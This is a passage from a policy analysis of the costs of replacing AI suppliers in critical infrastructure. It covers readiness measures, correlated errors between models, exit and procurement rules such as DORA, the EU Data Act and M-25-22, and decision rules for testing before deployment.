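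The layer costs money to build and maintain, and it can fail like any other software. It also can't hide every difference between models. Anthropic used to let developers set a "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes this setting, and Anthropic tells developers to use prompts instead. If the waterworks had relied on a low temperature to get consistent answers, it would have to rewrite its prompts and test them again.

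The operator also needs its own test set, a fixed collection of cases that any new model must pass. It might contain 3,000 situations from the waterworks' records, including frosts, burst mains and frozen sensors, with the acceptable answers its engineers agreed on. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo usually known as M-25-22, similarly requires US federal agencies to use data they have defined themselves when they evaluate AI independently. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Otherwise the vendor could tune its model to pass the test.

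Much of the cost of a test set is the time engineers spend judging each case and replacing old ones as the plant changes. A test set is also hard to keep secret with a hosted model, because the supplier receives every question the operator asks. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on those questions, as M-25-22 requires for agencies' non-public data unless the agency consents.

Operators should own their data, logs and prompts, and keep copies outside the supplier's systems. A useful log records the input, the answer, the model version and what the staff did next, so that engineers can turn past mistakes into test cases. Operators will need secure storage for these records, and a supplier may charge more if it can't use the data.

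OpenAI's recent changes show the risk of leaving prompts, evaluations and customised models with a supplier. In June 2026 it announced that on 30 November it would withdraw its service for storing reusable prompts and its tools for evaluating models. It is also closing its self-service system for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a customer's own examples. Existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, and a fine-tuned model shuts down when the general model it was built from does. A company that paid for fine-tuning may then have no model it can run elsewhere.

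The operator can also keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on its own computers, so that no supplier can retire or change the model without permission. The operator then has to pay for suitable hardware and for people who can run and secure it, and the model may be weaker than the best hosted ones. A local copy of the model already in use has the same faults as the original, so a local copy of a different model gives more protection.

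The most expensive measure is usually keeping a second supplier whose model the operator has already certified for the job. This requires another contract, another safety assessment and regular trials, and the operator has to repeat much of this when either supplier changes its model. The operator may also lose volume discounts by splitting the work. M-25-22 suggests that agencies favour vendors that don't use bulk pricing or minimum spending requirements, because such terms encourage customers to concentrate their spending on one supplier.

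### What readiness is worth

A measure is worth paying for if the yearly chance of having to leave the supplier, multiplied by the reduction in S, exceeds the measure's yearly cost. This is the same test used earlier for keeping an old pump controller. The invented figures below are for a large grid operator that would need £60 million to replace its AI supplier without preparation, and £15 million with all five measures.

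| Measure | Yearly cost | Reduction in S | Yearly chance of leaving at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common interface | £0.2 million | £8 million | 2.5% |
| Operator's own test set | £0.3 million | £10 million | 3.0% |
| Ownership of data, logs and prompts | £0.2 million | £10 million | 2.0% |
| Locally held weights | £0.5 million | £5 million | 10.0% |
| Second certified supplier | £0.8 million | £12 million | 6.7% |
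| All five | £2.0 million | £45 million | 4.4% |

If an operator has a 10% chance each year of having to leave its supplier, being ready to leave saves an expected £4.5 million and costs £2 million. Readiness breaks even at a 4.4% chance, or about one departure every 23 years. The 10% is a guess, because nobody has good data on how often infrastructure operators are forced to leave AI suppliers. But an operator only has to decide whether the chance is likely to be above 4.4%, which is easier than estimating it.

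The total can hide measures that cost more than they save. At a 5% chance of leaving, all five measures together gain £250,000 a year, but the three cheapest alone gain £700,000. The reductions also depend on one another. For example, a second supplier is worth less than £12 million if the operator has no test set for checking that supplier's model.

The operator may pay for readiness and never use it, as with insurance. If the chance of a forced departure is 10% a year, there is about a 35% chance that the operator will spend £20 million over ten years without facing one. But readiness also saves money when suppliers routinely retire models. If the operator has to update its model every 15 months and readiness cuts the cost of each update by £2.5 million, it saves an average of £2 million a year on updates alone, which covers the whole cost of readiness.

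The calculation also leaves out a safety benefit, because the 10% covers only forced departures. Lowering S makes an operator more willing to replace a faulty model by choice. With ten years of service left and a discount rate of 5%, an operator whose S is £60 million will tolerate any fault that costs it less than £7.8 million a year. If S is £15 million, the limit is £1.9 million. A fault that costs £5 million a year adds up to £38.6 million in present value over the ten years. The unprepared operator, with the higher S, would keep the model, while the prepared one would replace it and come out £23.6 million ahead.

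S also does not measure time very well. Locally held weights might be the only AI that could take over on the night a supplier goes bankrupt, even though they look like the worst purchase in the table. Their value then depends on how long the manual crews could have coped without them.

### Whether a second model fails separately

A second supplier protects well against bankruptcy, a price rise or a government ban, but less well against errors if both models make the same ones. The experiment with 27 separately written programs, mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how much shared errors matter (Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

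Students at two American universities wrote the programs, which decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their results with those of a trusted version. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed.

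At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

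Programs written at different universities shared failures, so being taught in the same department can't fully explain them. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults in common with others. Supporters of the multiple-version method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one small application and concludes only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

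The paper's failure counts support that more hopeful reading. Averaged over all pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 cases per million, roughly 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. But a single program failed on about 700 cases per million, so when one program failed, another chosen at random was still right about 98% of the time. A second version would have helped a great deal, though far less than an engineer who assumed independence would have claimed.

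Language models look less diverse. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

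An operator might run two models side by side and alert its staff whenever the models disagree. If the models disagreed as often as those on the first leaderboard, this would catch only 40% of the cases in which both were wrong, compared with 67% if they chose their wrong answers at random.

On the first leaderboard, models from different companies agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points less often than models from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. Pairs of better models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the two best models on the market, which an operator naturally wants, may well be among the most alike. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public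 link between them. A buyer should ask a second supplier whose model its product uses.

Shared errors can also make tests of a new model unreliable. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. Operators should therefore grade a new model against known outcomes or engineers' judgements, not just the old model's assessment.

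These results come from models that are now old, tested on general-knowledge questions and on rating job applicants, not on control-room work. They also concern which wrong answer two models choose, rather than how often both are wrong on the same question. The waterworks can measure how often both are wrong with its own test set. If each of two models fails on 60 of the 3,000 cases and the failures are independent, both should fail on about one case. If both fail on 20, the second model repeats a third of the first one's errors, and the operator should look for a different kind of model. A simple statistical forecast trained only on the plant's own readings might be less accurate overall but fail on different days.

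The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that the cost of writing multiple versions of the same program used to be a major obstacle, and that people have begun experimenting with the approach again now that language models have reduced that cost. But if one language model writes all three versions of a pump controller, their faults may not be independent.

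### What portability gives up

Portability has drawbacks besides the £2 million cost. Shelby advises firms, at least where portability matters, to avoid features that only one provider offers, but those features may be the reason for choosing that provider. A prompt that works adequately on three models may work less well on each than a prompt refined for that model. An extra layer and a second model also add maintenance work and give attackers more targets. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make even a hardware system less reliable, because it adds components.

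If the grid operator gave up features worth £3 million a year, the full cost of readiness would be £5 million, and the break-even chance of leaving would rise from 4.4% to 11.1%. At a 10% chance, the operator would do better to use the features and accept the lock-in, counting only its own costs and benefits. This is a good argument for accepting lock-in with an office tool or a system that can stop for a month. It is weaker for a system that an essential service needs, because a fault that stays in place also harms the public.

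An operator can often use a supplier's special features every day and still maintain a plainer version that works without them. The waterworks might accept forecasts that are 2% less accurate for the few months after a forced change. It would then pay to keep the plain version tested, but would still get the better performance in normal times. This won't work if the system depends on the special feature to be safe. In that case, the operator needs an equivalent from the second supplier before it relies on the first.

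Suppliers can also withdraw special features. OpenAI is withdrawing Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, on the same timetable as its stored prompts. Customers who built on it had about six months to move, even if they were happy with OpenAI.

### What exit rules now require

Several laws and government policies now deal with leaving a technology supplier, but most apply to finance or government.

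| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it cover AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions | Yes, when the AI supports a financial service |
| EU Data Act | Cloud providers with customers in the EU | Help with switching, within set time limits | Probably, if the AI is a cloud service, but the customer can't take the supplier's model |
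| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Arrangements for ending or transferring a service in an orderly way | Yes, if the Treasury designates the supplier |
| US memo M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Contract terms against lock-in | Yes, explicitly, but not in national security systems |

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires a financial firm to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business. The contract must provide a transition period in which the supplier continues the service. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology, so these rules apply to it. DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct European oversight. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses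 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

The Data Act's switching rules have applied since September 2025 and are not limited to finance, so a European water company can use them. A cloud provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The switch should then normally take no more than 30 days, though the provider can extend this to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Services built mainly for one customer, which could include an AI system made for a single plant, are exempt from that ban and from some technical duties. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed lighter rules for customised services under older contracts.

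The Data Act's switching rules don't mention AI models, but its definition of a cloud service is broad enough that many hosted models probably qualify. If a model qualifies, the customer can take its inputs and outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property, which would normally include the weights. The customer can therefore move its data to another supplier, but usually not the AI service itself.

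Britain's critical third parties regime puts duties on suppliers instead of on the banks that use them. Its rules have existed since November 2024 but bind only companies that the Treasury designates. In July 2026, Shelby still described designation of major AI and cloud providers as something commentators expected. Financial firms have their own duty to plan for leaving an important supplier, whether or not the Treasury has designated it.

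The American memo is the most specific about AI. Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive, such as transfer of the vendor's knowledge, portable data and models, and rights to code and models the vendor produces under the contract. The memo encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and to decide in advance what would make them stop using the system. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems, so it would not have applied to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), added to its policy database in May, still lists the memo and no successor.

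The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has added a contract clause on AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the March draft contained strict portability rules meant to prevent lock-in. The June draft gave the government ownership of all data and custom developments, according to the legal publisher PubKGroup. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, effective from 19 October, but doesn't mention either provision. The final version lets the government suspend a language model at any time and requires contractors to report, within seven days, any change that materially degrades performance or weakens safeguards.

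The final clause also caps the decommissioning costs a contractor owes at 25% of the affected order's value when the government ends a contract for cause. If the grid operator had such a clause and a £10 million order, it could recover at most £2.5 million of its £60 million S, so compensation would not make up for a lack of preparation.

None of these rules requires a privately owned American power or water company to plan its exit from an AI supplier. It can still copy the useful terms into its own contracts, and it should add a notice period, which the rules leave out, at least as long as it needs to test and certify a successor. The waterworks that needs 300 days of trials would need about a year's notice instead of the 60 days that Anthropic promises. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get that from a large supplier. If so, it should have a successor in trials at all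 times or choose a model that it can run itself.

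## How strict the standard for deployment should be

An exit plan limits the harm a bad AI system can do, but an operator still has to decide how safe a system must be before deploying it. Regulators have set several kinds of deployment standards for other dangerous technologies. Most of these standards don't depend on how hard the system would be to remove.

### Four kinds of standard

Suppose the waterworks' current pump controls have a 4% chance of causing a serious loss of supply in any year, and each loss would do £10 million of damage. Tests suggest the AI would lower that chance to 3%.

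One possible standard is that an AI system may be deployed if it performs better than the system it replaces. This standard is easy to explain, but operators can apply it only if they know how often the old system fails, which many have never measured. It is also lenient where the old system is poor.

A fixed risk limit of 1% a year would rule out the AI. Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is also a fixed limit. But the old pump controls would exceed the 1% limit by even more than the AI, so applying it only to new equipment would keep the more dangerous system running.

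British safety law generally requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second limiter would cost the waterworks £100,000 a year and cut the AI's risk from 3% to 1.5%. It would prevent £150,000 of damage in an average year, so the company would have to install it. Rebuilding the control room for £400,000 a year might then cut the risk to 1%, but that would prevent only another £50,000 of damage in an average year, and the company could reasonably refuse to pay eight times as much. The law gives no exact multiple, so two inspectors could disagree about a precaution that costs three times what it is worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies this test to risks between two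 limits. For members of the public, it generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The precautionary principle deals with harms that nobody can yet estimate well. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a technology to show that it is safe. The AI would probably not meet that requirement, because no feasible amount of testing can rule out every rare failure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, since keeping an old system has risks too. At the waterworks, for example, keeping the old system carries a risk of 4% a year.

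The switching cost, S, matters a great deal if the tests were wrong, but none of these calculations include it. Suppose the AI passed because it looked safer than the old controls, but the true risk with it is 8%, so it causes £400,000 more damage a year than they did. If the waterworks can go back to the old controls within a week, the mistake costs little once somebody discovers it. But ten years of the extra damage have a present value of only £3.1 million at a 5% discount rate, so if going back would cost £5 million, the company will keep the AI and the water supply will be less safe for a decade.

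### Deciding before the facts are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, that people know least about a technology when it is easiest to change. He doubted that better forecasting would help much and recommended choosing technologies whose errors people can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

Pendleton and colleagues want governments to act early, but they acknowledge that operators are taking on risks that are in some cases "not yet well understood".

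Two economics papers from 1974 explain why keeping a choice open has value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land now or later when development is irreversible and its environmental harm is uncertain. They showed that waiting has value if better information will arrive, even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk. This value is usually called option value, or more exactly quasi-option value. Claude Henry showed that anyone who replaces the uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

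A grid operator could make Henry's mistake with an AI system. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system is good and will bring £50 million of benefit over its life. There is a 20% chance that it is bad, in which case it does £20 million of harm before the operator removes it, and removal costs £50 million. The average outcome of deploying now is

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 70 = £26 million

This looks like a good investment. Waiting a year would cost the operator £10 million of benefit if the system is good. If the operator learns nothing during that year and deploys anyway, the average falls to £18 million. If a test shows for certain whether the system is bad, the operator avoids the £70 million loss, and the average rises to £32 million, or £31 million after paying £1 million for the test. Being able to act on the result is therefore worth £14 million, while the delay and the test cost £9 million.

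### When testing first pays

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let q be the chance that the system is bad, h the harm it does before removal, and S the switching cost. Let b be the benefit lost by waiting for a test if the system is good, c the cost of the test, and d the share of bad systems that the test catches.

An operator that deploys immediately has an expected loss of

q(h + S)

If it tests first, it always pays c. It loses b if the system is good, and it still suffers h + S if the system is bad and the test misses the fault:

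c + (1 − q)b + (1 − d)q(h + S)

Testing first is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

d × q × (h + S) > (1 − q)b + c

The left side is the loss the test is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of testing and waiting. With the grid operator's figures (q = 0.2, h = 20, b = 10 and c = 1, in millions of pounds), a perfect test is worthwhile once S exceeds £25 million. If the test catches only half of bad systems, S has to exceed £70 million. At the operator's actual S of £50 million, the average loss is £14 million with immediate deployment, £9 million with the perfect test and £16 million with the test that catches half, so the weaker test is worse than no test.

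| Chance that the system is bad | S above which a perfect test pays | S above which a test that catches half pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £190 million | £400 million |
| 10% | £80 million | £180 million |
| 20% | £25 million | £70 million |
| 40% | Any S | £15 million |

Solving for q turns the rule into a deployment standard that depends on replaceability. The operator should test further whenever the chance that the system is bad exceeds

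q* = (b + c) / (b + d(h + S))

If the test is perfect and S is zero, q* is 37%, so the operator can go ahead if it is at least 63% sure the system is good. It has to be 86% sure if S is £50 million, and 94% sure if S is £150 million. The harm, h, is the same in all three cases.

A pilot can be better than either choice. Suppose the operator runs the AI on one-tenth of the grid for the year. If the system is bad, it does £2 million of harm, and leaving costs another £2 million because little depends on it yet. If the system is good, the operator loses nine-tenths of the year's benefit, or £9 million. The expected loss is

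0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (2 + 2) = £8 million

This is £1 million less than with the perfect test, though the advantage disappears if running the pilot costs £1 million. The figure also depends on the pilot revealing the fault. If it doesn't, the operator expands the system and loses the full £70 million on top of the £2 million. The pilot has to reveal a bad system at least 93% of the time to beat the perfect test, and 56% of the time to beat immediate deployment.

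A real test before deployment will also miss some faults, and if it and the pilot find the same share, the pilot has the lower expected loss. So the choice depends mainly on which of the two finds more faults. A pilot lets the AI's decisions affect real equipment, but a small one in a mild season could easily miss a fault that appears only in a hard frost or across the whole grid. The cost of ending the pilot also stays at £2 million only if the operator keeps the old system and its staff.

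### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the operator will remove a bad system, but the operator will keep it if doing so would cost less than S. Suppose the fault would cost the grid operator another £30 million over the system's life. The operator then loses £50 million in total instead of £70 million, and testing first is only just worth its cost. Once S exceeds the operator's cost of keeping the system, a further rise in S gives the operator no extra reason to test, even if the fault harms its customers far more than it harms the operator.

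Tests can also reject good systems. If the test wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each rejected system would have brought in another £40 million, the expected cost of testing rises by £1.6 million. S then has to exceed £33 million, instead of £25 million, before a test that catches every bad system is worth its cost.

Nobody has good data on q for AI in infrastructure. An operator can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating the q at which the two choices cost the same, as with the chance of having to leave a supplier. If S is £50 million, the operator only has to judge whether q is above or below 14%. If its engineers can't tell, the two choices cost about the same on these figures, and it makes sense to choose the one that is easier to reverse.

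The rule also uses averages, so it treats a certain loss of £14 million the same as a one in 1,000 chance of losing £14 billion. A region that could not recover from the larger loss should give it more weight than the rule does. The case for precaution is strongest here, provided that somebody can describe how the disaster would happen.

Finally, the rule is written for a single operator. If ten utilities plan to buy the same model, one good test could protect all of them, but each would rather let another utility pay for it and deploy first. A regulator or trade body can solve this by paying for a shared test and asking the utilities to stagger their deployments. Each utility would still have to test its own configuration.

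### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, compared a policy that lets people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions tested over the short term, and in all of them over the long term (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*).

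RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale in 2040, already nearly perfect. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 26,000 fewer for each year of delay.

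In the test-first rule, those lives are part of b, the benefit lost by waiting. But Kalra and Groves compare cars whose safety is already known. In the early scenario the cars are 10% safer, so q is zero and a test can't be worth the delay. RAND acknowledges there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The study also changes the argument for waiting, because the cars improve mostly by driving. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives while the land is left undeveloped. If an operator can learn only by using the AI, it forgoes the AI's benefits while it waits and learns nothing. A pilot is then the natural choice, because the operator learns while S is still low.

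The record since 2017 doesn't settle the question, because events followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but that October Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, after years of trials with safety drivers. Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That estimate is much closer to the strict policies' thresholds than to the 10% policy's. The study also covered far fewer miles than the 275 million needed to compare deaths under the standard calculation.

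Nidhi Kalra had warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and suggested that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The backlash ended Cruise's service but did not halt the industry, as Waymo kept operating.

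California could take Cruise's cars off the road at once because San Francisco still had buses, taxis and people who could drive. S was low for the city, even though General Motors lost billions on the project. A city that had replaced its buses with driverless cars would have had a much harder choice after the same crash.

The argument against waiting is strongest where the current method regularly harms people and the AI could soon reduce that harm, as in breast screening. It is weaker for a pump controller that would save a little electricity, because a year's delay there costs money and little else.

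### How a strict standard can protect old systems

A strict standard can also keep worse systems in use. Under the US Clean Air Act, new power stations had to meet tighter emission limits than many existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty stations running. Infrastructure operators could likewise keep worse control systems if a new AI has to pass demanding tests that the old controls never had to pass.

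A stricter standard is meant to keep bad systems out, but it also makes it harder to replace a bad system that is already installed, because S includes the cost of approving a replacement. If the stricter standard doubled the £10 million for testing and recertification in the earlier forecasting example, S would rise from £45 million to £55 million. The smallest yearly loss that would justify replacing the faulty model would then rise from £7.0 million to £8.5 million.

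Fixed testing costs also favour large suppliers. If an assessment costs £1 million per product, a supplier with 100 customers can recover the cost by charging each £10,000, while a newcomer with five has to charge each £200,000. Customers may end up with fewer suppliers to switch to, which raises S again.

These are reasons to design the standard carefully, not to weaken it. A regulator can require installed systems to meet the same standard after a fixed period. It can give a replacement for a known faulty system provisional approval with narrow limits. It can also accept one supplier's general safety evidence at many sites, so that each operator has to test only its own configuration.

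### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

The state could instead let operators deploy what they like and make them pay for the harm. Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four considerations:

- If companies know more about the risks than the regulator does, liability works better, because each company can choose its own precautions.
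- If a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- The same is true if victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they can't trace the harm to its cause.
- Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everybody.

For AI in infrastructure, the first consideration favours liability, at least where the operator understands its plant and the supplier understands its model. But a company's inability to pay for the damage it causes is a strong reason for rules. Suppose a water company with assets of £50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a £400 million accident. The expected damage is £4 million a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is £500,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend £1 million a year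 on a precaution that removed the risk.

Harm can also be difficult to trace. For example, a credit model that has slowly got worse may harm thousands of people who never learn why a bank refused them. Contracts between companies weaken liability further. When Delta Air Lines blamed CrowdStrike for its losses in the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

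Shavell concludes that society often needs both rules before deployment and liability for harm afterward, and the record of replacements supports this. Rules before deployment do nothing about a fault discovered in the fifth year. Liability can make the operator count its customers' losses when it decides whether to keep a faulty system. In the forecasting example, an operator that had to compensate its customers would replace the faulty model.

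### What current rules require

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, use training data of suitable quality, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without review by an outside body.

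These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into certain regulated products, the duties start in August 2028.

These duties barely depend on how hard the AI would be to replace. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, which helps with fallback, but the supplier doesn't have to estimate what it would cost to stop using the system. An introductory note to the Act describes infrastructure safety components as systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". By that description, an AI that the waterworks can't run without might fall outside the category, although the Act's formal definition is broader.

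The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are in service before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually, but a private operator that installs an AI in 2027 could avoid the standard for years while S grows. The operator would also have a reason not to improve the system, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

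According to Shelby, the AI Act and similar frameworks deal with whether a system is trustworthy, while resilience rules, such as those for British banks, deal with whether the service survives when the system fails. A firm can comply fully with the trustworthiness rules and still depend on one supplier it can't replace. Shelby adds that different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely share a list of the AI systems they cover.

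*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget memo known as M-25-21, sets rules that US federal agencies must follow. The memo presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions in the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. Before deployment, the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect real use and compare its expected benefit with that of existing methods. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it. The memo does not bind private utilities, and it excludes national security systems.

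Replaceability affects the memo's requirements in two ways. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of them if the agency's chief AI officer approves, which agrees with the test-first rule because a pilot is easy to end. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That case is easier to make when an agency depends heavily on a system, so poor replaceability could perversely lead to a weaker standard. The Pentagon's exemptions for mission-critical uses of Claude followed similar logic. Vought also advises agencies to consider contract terms that guard against lock-in, but this is a recommendation and doesn't affect the tests.

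Agencies have hardly used the waivers so far. The memo's deadline for existing systems passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs said 90 high-impact uses complied and withdrew four others from service, while some departments missed the deadline. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which removed them from the requirements. The change may have been correct for an office assistant, but it shows that an agency can avoid the standard without a waiver.

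Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the infrastructure security agency CISA, has since gone further, with a directive in effect since September that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, which should preserve the memo's minimum. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to Wilkinson that a rule that allows itself to be waived is not a rule.

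NIST is planning guidance for infrastructure operators themselves. Its general framework dates from January 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the president ordered agencies on 29 September to use for AI.

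The infrastructure profile will apply the framework to power, water and similar services. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley includes plans for rigorous testing, predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", where a system loses performance gradually under stress instead of stopping suddenly. One of their examples is an optimisation system that alerts its human supervisors as it degrades. These features would make a fallback easier to use. The note does not cover replacing a system or setting a higher standard for one that is hard to remove.

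| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main demands before deployment | Effect of poor replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, self-assessment | None on the tests; systems installed early may be exempt |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Realistic testing, impact assessment, internal review, signed acceptance of risk | Could make a waiver easier to justify |
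| NIST's planned profile | Nobody, because it will be voluntary | Not yet written; plans cover testing and fail-safe operation | None in the plans |

M-25-21 would be the easiest of the three to change. Its impact assessment already includes costs and a comparison with existing methods, so the Office of Management and Budget could add estimates of S and of how long a replacement would take, and require stronger evidence as either rises.

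Such a rule would reward operators for keeping systems replaceable. The five readiness measures described earlier cut a grid operator's S from £60 million to £15 million. With the other figures from this section's example, this reduction would lower the confidence the operator needs before deployment from 88% to 76%. The rule would also give operators a reason to understate S, so an assessor should give more weight to a timed drill or a trial migration than to the operator's estimate.
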